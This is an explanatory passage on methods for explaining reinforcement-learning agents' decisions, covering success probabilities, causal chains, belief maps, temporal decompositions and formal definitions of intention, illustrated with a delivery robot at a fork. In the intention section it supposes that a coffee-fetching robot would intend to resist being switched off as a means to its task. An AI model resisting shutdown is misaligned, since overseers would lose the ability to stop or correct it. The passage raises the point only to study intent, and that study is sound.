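The memory-based method counts how often the agent took an action in a state, and how many of those times the episode ended in success. If the fork robot has tried to cross the bridge 50 times and fallen 10 times, its estimated chance of success is 40/50, or 80%. The counts go back to the start of training, so they include trips from before the agent had learned the task. The agent must also store every step of each episode, which takes too much memory for large problems.

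The learning-based method keeps a second table, with a success value ℙ beside each Q-value, and updates it after every step:

$$\mathbb{P}(s,a)\leftarrow\mathbb{P}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\varphi+\mathbb{P}(s',a')-\mathbb{P}(s,a)\big]$$

The flag φ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. For the fork robot, ℙ approaches 1 for the long road and 0.8 for the bridge. Each value is the delivery component from reward decomposition divided by 10, so in this case the method amounts to keeping the delivery component and dropping the rest.

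The introspection-based method needs no extra memory, because it converts the Q-value itself. It assumes that the agent earns a single reward R^T at the end, and that the Q-value is lower than R^T only because of discounting. The ratio of the two then indicates how many steps remain, and a logarithm turns this into a figure between 0 and 1 (leaving out a factor for random transitions):

$$\hat P\approx\tfrac12\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T}+1$$

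This measures distance, so with γ = 0.9 each extra step lowers the "probability" by about 2.3 percentage points, even on a safe route. In simulated tasks, Cruz and colleagues found that the learning-based and introspection-based estimates agreed closely with the memory-based counts. Their navigation task had wrong exits in every room, so longer routes were probably also riskier. At the fork, the longer route is the safer one. With R^T = 10, the formula gives 85% for the long road and 80% for the bridge, although the road never fails.

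In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) asked 228 people recruited online to each rate the usefulness of eight explanations from 0 to 10. The explanations covered four settings, including a robot arm that sorted objects and a real humanoid robot. For each action, participants saw either a Q-value or a percentage, chosen at random. For example, they read that a robot had moved east either because the move "has a Q-value of -0.411" or because it had a 65.6% chance of reaching its target. Participants rated the percentages higher and disagreed less about them, and they preferred explanations that compared two actions. But the comparison is a weak test of the percentages, because a bare Q-value means little to people who have never heard of one. Cruz and colleagues also acknowledge that people who only watched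 the robots may not be the best judges of which explanations are useful.

A probability of success can also fail to explain the choice. In the learning-based method, the agent chooses actions using the Q-values and uses the success values only for explanations. If the chance of a fall at the fork were 0.1, the bridge would be worth 6 and the robot would take it. The robot would then explain that it chose a 90% chance of success over a 100% chance, without mentioning that the bridge saves three steps, because the probability of success doesn't take steps into account.

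### Chains from an action to a reward

Users may also want to know how an action leads to success. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a causal model, a set of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on others. Its *action influence model* attaches an action to every causal link. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes this model as a set of ordinary causal models, one for each action.

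The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with four actions and nine variables. Building a supply depot lets the agent support more units, which then destroy more enemy units and buildings, earning the agent its reward. A person draws the links, and the program then fits the equations to steps recorded during training. After each step, it updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

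The program answers "why this action?" by following the links from the action to the rewards and keeping only the first and last links of the chain. The variables just before the reward serve as the goal, so the goal is whatever event the designer chose to reward. The program answers "why not that action?" by calculating the variable values at which the other action would have been better and comparing them with the current values. In one case, the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks because it had one depot and the desirable number, according to the model, was three.

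Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the game and could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
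| Variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so the group without explanations learned very little from the clips. Participants who saw the causal chain scored significantly higher than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.006) or the single variable (p = 0.034). Scores with the detailed version did not differ significantly from either of those two groups. Participants also found the causal chain more complete and satisfying than the single variable, but their trust in the agent did not differ significantly.

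### Actions that make other actions possible

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, identifies a weakness in their model. Its equations describe the environment, not the agent's policy, so they can show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. For example, the model would give the same explanation for a depot the agent built by accident as for one it built on purpose.

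They therefore train a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the agent's recorded choices. The explanation keeps only the variables that appear both in the tests for the action and in its causal chain. How well the explanation represents the agent depends on how well the tree imitates it. The tree predicted 97% of the agent's actions in *StarCraft II* but only 73% in Lunar Lander.

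The researchers also collected 240 explanations 30 people wrote about the *StarCraft II* agent. Many mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks. Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. To produce such chains, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the later action from the preceding states and actions. An explanation can then state that the agent trains a marine to enable an attack, with the aim of destroying enemy units and buildings.

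In a study with 90 people, each participant saw three scenarios, one without explanations, one with causal chains and one with the new *distal* explanations. The table shows the proportion of correct answers:

| Scenario | None | Causal chain | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 0.38 | about 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Building together with the agent | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

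Distal explanations did better than no explanation in every scenario, but they did significantly better than causal chains only in the joint building task. In that task, participants had to say what they would do to help the agent, rather than predict what it would do next. An explanation that names the action the agent is preparing for may nearly give away the answer, so the large gain is clearer evidence that these explanations help with teamwork than that they improve understanding of the agent.

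### Recent work on causal graphs and alternative situations

The hand-drawn graph remained a limitation. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) builds the graph from recorded games, although experts still choose the variables. In its main test environment, a strategy game called MicroRTS, the variables are the numbers of each type of unit on each side. For every pair of variables, the program estimates how much a change in one affects the next change in the other, holding the remaining variables constant. It draws a link only if at least 97.5% of its estimates have the same sign. This method assumes that the experts have included every variable that matters.

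Zhang and colleagues tested how well the graphs matched the agents' behavior by predicting each action from the variables that the graph linked to it. They counted only situations where the graph had such links. The predictions were 86.0% accurate in a small version of MicroRTS and 88.7% accurate in Lunar Lander, compared with 80.3% and 85.1% for a decision tree. The decision tree did better on a simple balancing task. Building a graph took half a second or less, while older methods took up to 23 seconds.

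Zhang and colleagues also asked eight experienced players to predict how a MicroRTS game would continue. The players gave eight correct answers out of eight with the graphs and four out of eight without them, even though without the graphs they could look at earlier states and at scores for the importance of each variable. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory because the group was so small. They add that the graphs imitate the policy's behaviour in the recorded games and do not recover the agent's internal reasoning.

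Another way to explain an action is to find a situation in which the agent would have acted differently. For the robot at the fork, the explanation could be that it would have taken the bridge if the road had been closed. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four methods for finding such situations. The agent in the study moves bikes between five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme, and loses points for every shortage.

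One of the methods trains a neural network to generate alternative situations. It needed many hours of training but then took less than a millisecond per explanation. However, 18% of the situations it generated were impossible, such as a station holding more bikes than it had room for. The other three search for situations the agent could reach in the simulator by changing its past or future actions. All their situations were possible, but each took between 35 and 191 seconds to find. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether any of the explanations help users. An alternative situation shows what the choice depends on, which is useful for checking a policy, but it doesn't show which outcome the agent expects.

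### When the simulator underrates a fall

All explanations by simulated consequences depend on the transition model, and the model is likely to be weakest for the foil, which a trained agent rarely tries. Suppose engineers fit the fork simulator to logs in which the robot crossed the bridge only 20 times and fell once. The true risk is 0.2, but a sample this lucky turns up about 7% of the time. The simulator then puts the risk at 0.05:

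| | Long road | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's learned Q-value | 5 | 4 |
| Average return in the simulator | 5 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 2 = 7 |

The robot still takes the long road, because it learned its values from longer experience that included more falls. But the simulated consequences now make the bridge look better, with a 95% chance of delivery and three steps saved. The user would conclude that the robot had made a mistake or that it prefers puddles, when in fact its choice is correct and the explanation is wrong.

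If the robot had learned in the faulty simulator, the error would be harder to notice. Its value for the bridge would be 7, so it would cross, and the explanation would match its choice. The explanation would be right about why the robot crossed, but it would give the rate of falls as one in twenty crossings when the real rate is one in five. Comparing the simulator with real trips would expose both errors if the robot crossed the bridge often enough. Another option is to record what the agent expects while it learns, as belief maps do, so that the explanation is at least based on the same experience as the Q-values.

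Even a perfect simulator would not show which rewards the robot's values were based on. A second robot's designer might forget to penalise falls but give 3 points for driving through the puddle. For this robot, the bridge would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 and the long road 10 − 5 + 3 = 8, so it would also take the long road. Simulating either route would show the same deliveries, falls and wet wheels for both robots, and a user would naturally conclude that both are avoiding the fall. Reward decomposition would distinguish them, because the second robot's advantages include +3 for the puddle and nothing for falls. If the puddle dried up and both robots were retrained, only the second would switch to the bridge.

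## Can the agent's own expectations be recorded as it learns?

A simulator can show what would happen to the robot on each route, but the robot may have learned its Q-values from quite different experience. To capture what the agent itself expected, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, have it learn a *belief map* alongside each Q-value during training. This is a table of how often the agent expects to visit each future state. The paper calls this an explanation by intended outcomes, although the table includes everything the agent expects, wanted or not. It also argues that nobody can produce such explanations for an ordinary agent after training, because Q-values don't preserve the necessary information.

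### One Q-value, several futures

Their argument depends on *value ambiguity*, which means that the same Q-values are compatible with different expected futures. If the chance of a fall from the bridge were 0.15 instead of 0.2, both routes would be worth exactly 5, and the first step from the depot to the fork would be worth −1 + 5 = 4. One robot might always break the tie by taking the bridge and another by taking the road. Their tables of Q-values would be identical, so nobody could tell from the tables which robot was about to risk a fall.

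A single Q-value can be ambiguous even without a tie. The bridge with its usual risk is worth 4, and so is a six-step road with no risk.

### A second table that learns in step with the first

The belief map for an action in a state is a list, written H(s,a), with one entry for each state and action that could come later. After every step, the agent updates the list with a copy of the Q-learning rule:

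$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(\mathbb{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,H(s',a^*)-H(s,a)\big),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The only new part is 𝟙, which replaces the reward. It is a list with a 1 for the state and action the agent has just visited and a 0 everywhere else. The agent therefore learns expected visits the same way it learns expected reward.

For the bridge, we can give "delivered" and "fallen" their own entries. With no discounting, the finished map looks like this:

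| Entry | Expected visits | Reward per visit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step on the bridge | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second step on the bridge | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Delivered | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Fallen | 0.2 | −10 | −2 |
| Total | | | 4 |

The total is the Q-value of the bridge. Yau and colleagues prove that this always works, so that multiplying each entry of the map by its reward and adding up the products gives the Q-value:

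$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{x}H(s,a)[x]\,R(x)$$

The proof is by induction. Both tables start at zero, so the equation holds before training. Now suppose it holds for every state and action before some update. Multiplying the map's update by the rewards turns the visit marker into the reward r just received, H(s′,a\*) into Q(s′,a\*), and the old map into the old Q-value. The result is the ordinary Q-learning update, so the equation still holds after this update and, by induction, after every later one.

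This guarantees that the events in the map, multiplied by their rewards, add up to the Q-value. For example, suppose the robot is at the second step on the bridge, with both tables at zero and a learning rate of 0.1. It crosses safely and earns −1 + 10 = 9, so the Q-value becomes 0.9 and the map contains 0.1 of a step and 0.1 of a delivery. On its next crossing it falls and earns −11, so the Q-value drops to 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.29. The map now contains 0.19 of a step, 0.09 of a delivery and 0.1 of a fall. Multiplied by their rewards of −1, 10 and −10, these also add up to −0.19 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.29.

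The two tables match exactly, but both are badly wrong, since a robot taking the second step will take it once, not 0.19 times. The theorem guarantees that the map agrees with the Q-value, but not that either is accurate. This agreement is an advantage when explaining the agent's choice, because whatever distorted the Q-value distorted the map in the same way.

The proof requires both tables to use the same experience, learning rate, discount factor and next action, and each entry to have a fixed reward. The designer also has to choose the entries carefully. If the map listed only steps, the second step on the bridge would have an average reward of −1 + 8 − 2 = 5. The total would still be 4, but the explanation would no longer include the fall.

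Like reward decomposition, the products also let us distinguish the robot that avoids falls from the one that likes puddles, even though both robots expect the same visits.

### Blackjack, a balancing pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps in three standard test environments, including blackjack, in which a player draws cards to get as close to 21 as possible and loses by going over, or "bust". One of their blackjack agents learned from a small buffer of past experience that it could not add to. It stopped drawing cards early, and its belief map showed that it expected to go bust if it drew again.

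The same thing could happen at the fork. Suppose the true chance of a fall is 0.1, which makes the bridge worth 6, but three of the ten stored crossings the robot learned from ended in a fall. The robot then values the bridge at 7 − 3 − 2 = 2 and takes the long road, which is worth 5. A simulation with the true risk would show a 90% chance of delivery over the bridge and wouldn't explain why the robot avoided it. The belief map would contain 0.3 falls, which explains the choice and lets an engineer see what to fix.

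In *cartpole*, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, the belief maps disagreed with simulations of the agent's behaviour. The simulation is the better guide to what the cart will do next, while the map is meant to show what the agent's values were based on. A disagreement between them is hard to interpret because the agent may have wrong expectations, or the map may record them poorly, especially if a neural network had to learn the map.

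The taxi agent had to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination, and its belief maps showed two equally good routes. This is an example of value ambiguity, because comparing Q-values could not have shown which way the taxi expected to go. However, the map averages over the agent's training. If the better-looking route at the tied fork changed back and forth while the robot learned, the map at the depot could show half a visit to each route, even though the trained robot always takes the same one. A robot that picks a route at random would produce the same numbers.

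Belief maps suit problems with few states. An agent with 500 states and 6 actions stores 3,000 Q-values, and each Q-value needs a map with 3,000 entries, which makes 9 million numbers in total. Larger problems need neural networks, and Yau and colleagues cannot guarantee that the products still add up to the Q-value the agent uses. Their proof by induction relies on every update changing one Q-value and one map in the same way. When a network's weights change, its outputs for many other states change too, and a network trained on visits will not make the same errors as a network trained on rewards.

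### What the impossibility proof rules out

The proof in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) shows that an agent's intended outcomes can't always be recovered from its Q-values. It doesn't show that they never can be, so Yau and colleagues go further than the proof supports when they say it makes general methods for explaining intended outcomes after training impossible in traditional reinforcement learning. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer read the theorem as a single counterexample.

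An engineer also usually has more than the Q-values. At the tied fork, knowing how the robot breaks ties or watching it make one trip would be enough. With the policy and a good model of the environment, we can calculate how often the agent will visit each state. With a complete log of training, we could repeat every update in the original order and rebuild the belief map. The agent with the fixed buffer is the easiest case, because anyone who still has the buffer can count how often a further card led to a bust. The inner layers of a deep agent's network may also contain information that its final output leaves out, and the theorem does not cover what we could learn from them.

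The narrower claim that remains is that the finished policy and the environment alone show what the agent will do and what will follow, but may not show that the agent expected something else. The value of recording expectations during training therefore depends on how often agents are wrong about the consequences of their actions. The same reviewer asked what belief maps offer beyond simulating the policy, apart from revealing such errors. Yau and colleagues answered with an example of an agent whose expectations differed from reality. The reviewer replied that the example showed such cases can be engineered, but not that they arise in realistic settings. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) likewise asked for experiments to show that the assumed mismatch occurs in the real world.

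Another reviewer wanted a way to check whether the maps show anything about the agent's intentions. The reviewer suggested either building an agent with a known purpose and comparing that purpose with its map, or using the map to change the agent's behaviour. The blackjack agent would suit the second test. If it stops early because it expects to go bust, then training it on more games in which another card was safe should make it draw more often.

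### An older table of expected visits

The idea of learning expected visits is much older than its use in explanations. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the *successor representation* to help agents apply what they learn in one state to others. It describes a state by the states that tend to follow it, so that places with similar futures get similar descriptions. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as the expected number of future visits to each state under a policy, with later visits discounted:

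$$M^{\pi}(s,\tilde{s})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{I}[s_{t+1}=\tilde{s}]\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

Here s̃ is a possible future state, H is the number of steps to look ahead, and 𝕀 is 1 when the agent visits s̃ and 0 otherwise. An agent can learn these numbers with standard algorithms. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) describes the main change, which is to replace the reward with a counter of visits.

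A belief map is therefore very close to a successor representation that also tracks actions. The two differ mainly in how they are used. Yau and colleagues' agent chooses actions by its Q-values and uses the belief map to explain them. An agent with a successor representation can use it to make decisions, by calculating values from expected visits and current rewards.

Such an agent can therefore respond quickly when only the rewards change. If the customer cancels all orders, the robot can immediately recalculate the bridge as −4 and the long road as −5, whereas the ordinary Q-learning robot had to make wasted journeys before its values reflected the change. However, like the components in reward decomposition, the table is still based on the old policy. At the depot it gives the first step a value of −6, which assumes the long road, although taking the bridge would now make it −5. Carvalho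 and colleagues describe a general trade-off: with a model of the environment, an agent can answer almost any question about the future if it has time to run the model, whereas with stored predictions it can answer a few questions immediately.

They also note that keeping predictions about every state becomes impractical in large problems. One remedy is *successor features*, which predict how much of certain features the agent will encounter instead of which states it will visit. For the fork robot, the features might be deliveries, falls and steps. If people can understand the features, the predictions can also serve as explanations.

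### Predictions the agent has to use

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, build an agent that cannot choose without such predictions. For each action, one network predicts the future totals of features that a designer has named. A second network, the combining function C, receives only these predictions and turns them into a Q-value:

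$$Q(s,a)=C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

They call the predictions *embedded* because the agent uses them to choose its actions, and *self-predictions* because they predict what will happen under the agent's own policy. Training adjusts the combining function to predict rewards and the other network to predict the named features. The training signal for rewards does not alter the feature predictions, so the agent cannot improve its score by making "expected falls" stand for something else.

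If C is a weighted sum of the reward types, this is reward decomposition. A more general C allows rewards to interact. Suppose the robot delivers hot food that earns 20 points on arrival, minus 1 for every step, and nothing if the robot falls. The bridge is worth 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 and the long road is worth 15. The effect of a longer trip now depends on how likely the food is to arrive, so no fixed weight for steps would be correct.

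Lin and colleagues handle this with *integrated gradients*. The method averages the slope of C along a straight line from the predictions for the rejected action to the predictions for the chosen action. Each feature's contribution is its average slope multiplied by the difference in its prediction. From the bridge to the long road, the chance of delivery rises by 0.2, which at an average slope of 16.5 contributes +3.3. The trip gets 3 steps longer, which at an average slope of −0.9 contributes −2.7. The contributions sum to 0.6, which is exactly the difference between the Q-values. Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if its contributions add up to that difference. When there are many features, they shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation.

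The policy depends on predictions that describe the policy itself. Lin and colleagues prove that, despite this circularity, an agent that stores everything in tables still converges to the best policy, and its predictions end up within any chosen distance of the correct values. The proof assumes that the features contain enough information and that the agent keeps the predictions it learns from fixed for long enough between updates. Whether it extends to continuous updating, as in ordinary Q-learning, is an open problem.

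Lin and colleagues' neural-network agents performed about as well as ordinary Deep Q-Networks in cartpole and Lunar Lander over ten training runs. In *Tug of War*, a strategy game the researchers built inside StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won almost every game against the opponent it had trained with, but an agent with 131 features was less stable. The researchers also checked the predictions against simulations of each agent's own policy and found only small errors by the end of training.

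The most informative explanations were of mistakes. In one cartpole state, the cart was close to the right edge and the agent pushed it left, mainly because this would bring the cart back within safe limits. Lin and colleagues then reversed the sign of every number in the state, which put the cart close to the left edge. The agent still pushed left, towards failure. The explanation showed that the agent relied on the pole's angle and gave too little weight to the edge. Lin and colleagues presume that it had seldom been in such a position during training.

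In Tug of War, an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent lost because it barely defended the lower of two lanes. It predicted that a stronger defence would help there, but also that it would do more damage in the upper lane by saving its money. It had never lost to this sort of attack in training. A comparison of Q-values would have shown only that the agent rated the losing move higher. The researchers selected and interpreted these examples themselves, and they left it to future studies to test whether users would spot such flaws.

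### When the rewards and events will come

None of these tables records when something will happen, and discounting can make them misleading. With γ = 0.9, a delivery over the bridge, one step after the start, counts as 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of a visit, while a delivery by the long road, four steps after the start, counts as 0.66. A user who read these entries as probabilities would wrongly conclude that the long road, which is the safe route, is less likely to succeed than the bridge.

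Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, replace the Q-value with a list of the next N expected rewards, plus one last number for everything after that. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two directions have these values:

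| Direction | Discounted reward at each step | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 | 3.52 |

The lists show that the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner. The Q-values alone can't show this, because each Q-value is the sum of a list and the list can't be recovered from its sum.

To learn the list, the agent puts the reward it has just received in first place and moves its predictions for the next state back by one place. Towers and colleagues found that they had to train every place separately, because when they trained only the total, it could be right even if the individual predictions were wrong. For long tasks, one place can cover several steps, which requires fewer outputs but makes the timing less precise.

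Towers and colleagues tested this on Atari games, starting from agents that others had already trained. A new agent learned from the old agent's stored experience and imitated its choices, then continued to practise on its own. In *Breakout*, *Space Invaders* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, the new agents scored about as well as the old ones. Training ran roughly 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because the old agent also had to run.

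In *Space Invaders*, the new agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps, which fits how often it can shoot. It was confident about rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead and spread its predictions of later ones over several steps. In *Seaquest*, Towers and colleagues compared the agent's predictions for firing and waiting. The agent expected a similar reward in both cases, but slightly later if it waited, and the predictions after that were almost the same. The agent would probably fire a moment later if it didn't fire now.

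However, these are the new agent's expectations. Its Q-values came close to the old agent's, but because of value ambiguity, this doesn't show that the old agent expected the same rewards at the same times. To explain an agent already in use, an engineer would have to replace it with the retrained one.

The list also averages over chance, so it still hides the fall. For the bridge it would be −1, 5, but the robot never earns 5 on the second step. It earns either 9 or −11.

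In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) avoid this by predicting named events for each future step. For the bridge, the explanation would give an 80% chance of delivery and a 20% chance of a fall on step 2. For the long road, it would give a 100% chance of delivery on step 5.

Their method starts from a finished policy and doesn't need to know how that policy works. For each event, a separate program called an explainer learns how often the event will occur within one step, within two steps, and so on up to a limit. It builds each of these totals from the next shorter one:

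$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow Q_h(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(o+\gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a')-Q_h(s,a)\big)$$

Here h is the number of steps covered, o is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action that the explained policy takes next. Subtracting the total for four steps from the total for five gives the chance of the event on the fifth step (after removing any discount). Because the rule always uses the action that the explained policy would take next, the explainer can learn from exploratory trips that include actions the policy would not take. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the totals converge to the correct values when the explainer stores them in tables and keeps trying every action.

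They tested it on a taxi that uses fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic at every move. The penalty for running out of fuel is 100 points. With 10 units of fuel, the explanation showed that the taxi would probably pick up the passenger on step 4 or 5 and finish by about step 10. With 9 units, it showed that the taxi would go to the petrol station first and pick up the passenger no earlier than step 18. A user could see from this the fuel level at which the policy starts refuelling first. In another state, the explanation showed that following the policy carried about a 50% risk of running out of fuel, which might lead a designer to raise the penalty.

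Ruggeri and colleagues also compared the predictions with exact calculations for the states that the taxi met in 10,000 episodes. They found average squared errors below 0.001 and concluded that the explanations are reliable. However, the worst predictions for actions that the policy chose were off by 0.12 to 0.28, depending on the event, and those for actions that it rejected were off by 0.2 to 0.78. Such errors must be rare, given the small averages, but the largest were for some of the rejected actions, which are what users want to know about when they ask "why not?"

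### What each method adds to training

| Method | What has to be added | When | Does the agent choose by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map | A list of expected visits for every Q-value | During training | No |
| Successor representation | A table of expected visits, and the reward for each state | During training | Yes, if it calculates its values from the table |
| Embedded self-predictions | Named features, a network that predicts them and a network that combines them | During training | Yes |
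| Temporal reward decomposition | A list of rewards in place of each Q-value | During training or retraining | Yes, by the sum of the list |
| Temporal policy decomposition | Named outcomes and an explainer for each | After training | No |

Belief maps cover every state, so they require the least advance planning about what users will ask but take up a lot of memory. Embedded self-predictions need far fewer numbers and stay connected to the agent's choice in large networks. But someone has to choose the features before training, and poorly chosen features can make the agent itself perform worse.

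Temporal policy decomposition doesn't change the agent and can answer new questions later, if the agent's environment is available for more training. But it reports the explainer's expectations, which can differ from the agent's. For the robot that learned from ten unlucky crossings, a well-trained explainer would give the true 10% risk of a fall, while the belief map would give the 30% estimate that kept the robot off the bridge.

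## When does an expected outcome count as an intended one?

An outcome seems to count as intended when the agent's choice depended on it, however likely it was. The robot that takes the long road is certain to wet its wheels, but doing so serves no purpose. The robot that risks the bridge is trying to deliver its parcel, even though it succeeds only 80% of the time. A belief map or a simulation of the long road would list the puddle beside the delivery, but the probabilities don't show which was the purpose of the trip. Several researchers have turned this idea of dependence into definitions that we can calculate.

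### Guaranteeing the outcome on the other route

Suppose an agent chose action a over action a′. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say the agent intended to cause an outcome if a′ would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed under a′ too. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew it would happen.

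At the fork, we can take each outcome of the long road, guarantee it on the bridge, and see whether the bridge becomes worth at least 5:

| Outcome guaranteed on the bridge | Value of the bridge | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | |
| Parcel delivered | 10 − 2 = 8 | Yes |
| Wet wheels | 4 | No |
| Five steps used | 8 − 2 − 5 = 1 | No |

The second row assumes that a trip ends either in a delivery or in a fall, so guaranteeing one rules out the other.

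The test also distinguishes this robot from the one whose designer rewarded the puddle with 3 points and forgot to penalise falls. For that robot, the bridge is worth 6 and the long road 8. Guaranteeing the puddle raises the bridge's value to 9, so the robot did intend to wet its wheels. It also intended the delivery, but only just, because guaranteeing the delivery raises the bridge's value to 8, which ties with the long road.

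Ward and colleagues also give a quick way to rule outcomes out. They draw a diagram with arrows from the decision to its effects and from the effects to the reward, and prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that lie on a path from the decision to the reward. The first robot therefore doesn't intend to get its wheels wet, because no arrow leads from wet wheels to any reward. The path can have many stages, so the definition covers means as well as ends. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist being switched off before it has finished, because if any of these steps were going to happen anyway, the robot could skip it.

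Lawyers call this *direct intent*. They also recognise *indirect intent*, which includes side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane to collect its insurance indirectly intends to kill the passengers. By that standard, our robot intends to wet its wheels. Direct intent is the better guide to why an agent acted, but someone deciding whom to blame may well care about both.

### Several reasons at once

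Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain a choice. Suppose each step costs only half a point, which makes the long road worth 7.5 and the bridge 5. Suppose also that we treat delivery of the parcel and damage from a fall as separate outcomes, so that someone else could deliver the parcel after the robot fell. Guaranteeing the delivery raises the bridge's value to 7, and so does ruling out the damage. Either change alone leaves the bridge worth less than the long road, but both together raise its value to 9.

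Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if all of them were guaranteed, but not if any were left out. The agent intends every outcome in such a set. Here the set contains the delivery and the absence of damage but not the puddle, because the first two are enough.

This resembles the minimal sufficient explanation, but the two can differ. At the original fork, the minimal sufficient explanation had to include both advantages, worth 2 points each, to outweigh the three extra steps. But the long road wins by only 1 point, so giving the bridge either advantage would reverse the choice. Each advantage is therefore an intended outcome by itself.

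### Compared with what?

Ward and colleagues build on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which compares an action only with a *reference set* of alternatives. This set might include doing nothing or doing what people would normally expect of the agent.

The choice of reference set can change which intentions we find. In one of their examples, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10 points to him. Any rescue subtracts 1 point, and saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which subtracts another 10.5. He saves George, which scores 9 points, while saving Tom and Jim would score 8.5. If we compare his choice with doing nothing, he intended only to save George, since doing nothing would also have spared his shoes. If we compare it with saving Tom and Jim,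 he also intended to spare his shoes.

At the fork, too, the robot's intention depends on the alternative. Compared with taking the bridge, the robot intends to avoid a fall. Compared with staying where it is, which earns 0, it doesn't intend to avoid a fall, because staying is already safe. It does intend to deliver the parcel, because staying would be worth 10 if the parcel arrived anyway. So "to avoid a fall" answers "why not the bridge?" and "to deliver the parcel" answers "why go at all?" An explanation program has to identify which alternative the user has in mind.

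Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two stages. In the first, an agent intends to affect a variable, such as whether a patient lives. A doctor who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends to affect that variable, but if the patient dies, he didn't intend the death. In the second stage, as Ward and colleagues restate it, the agent intends the best value of the variable that its action could produce.

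Ward and colleagues object that the best outcome may be one the agent can't influence. They imagine a program that recommends videos and earns points for the time people spend watching. It earns the most points when a user falls asleep with the app running, which happens regardless of what it recommends. The older definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. Their definition gets this case right because it limits intention to circumstances where the agent's decision affects the outcome.

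That limit has an odd consequence at the fork. If the bridge is the only alternative, the robot intentionally causes the delivery on only one trip in five, because on the other four the bridge would have held and the parcel would have arrived by either route. Adding the option of staying put removes the oddity, since the parcel would not have arrived if the robot had not moved.

### Whose model of the world?

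All these calculations should use the agent's own expectations. Ward and colleagues borrow a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted to kill his uncle and did, but not intentionally, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

The same issue arises with the robot that learned from ten unlucky crossings and so expected a 30% risk of a fall instead of the true 10%. If we use the true risk, the bridge is already worth more than the long road, so the test finds no outcome that explains the robot's choice. If we use the robot's own estimate, the bridge is worth 2 and a guaranteed delivery raises it to 8, so the robot intended the delivery. A belief map would contain that estimate, but most trained agents have nothing like it.

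Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that relies only on the agent's behaviour. We guarantee an outcome in the agent's actual surroundings and see whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always finds the best policy after such a change and alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

The fork robot doesn't meet this condition. If engineers put rails on the bridge, the robot would still act on its old values and take the long road, so by this test it would intend nothing. With further learning, it would eventually switch to the bridge, but that would show what training tends to produce, which may not be what the robot intended on its original trip.

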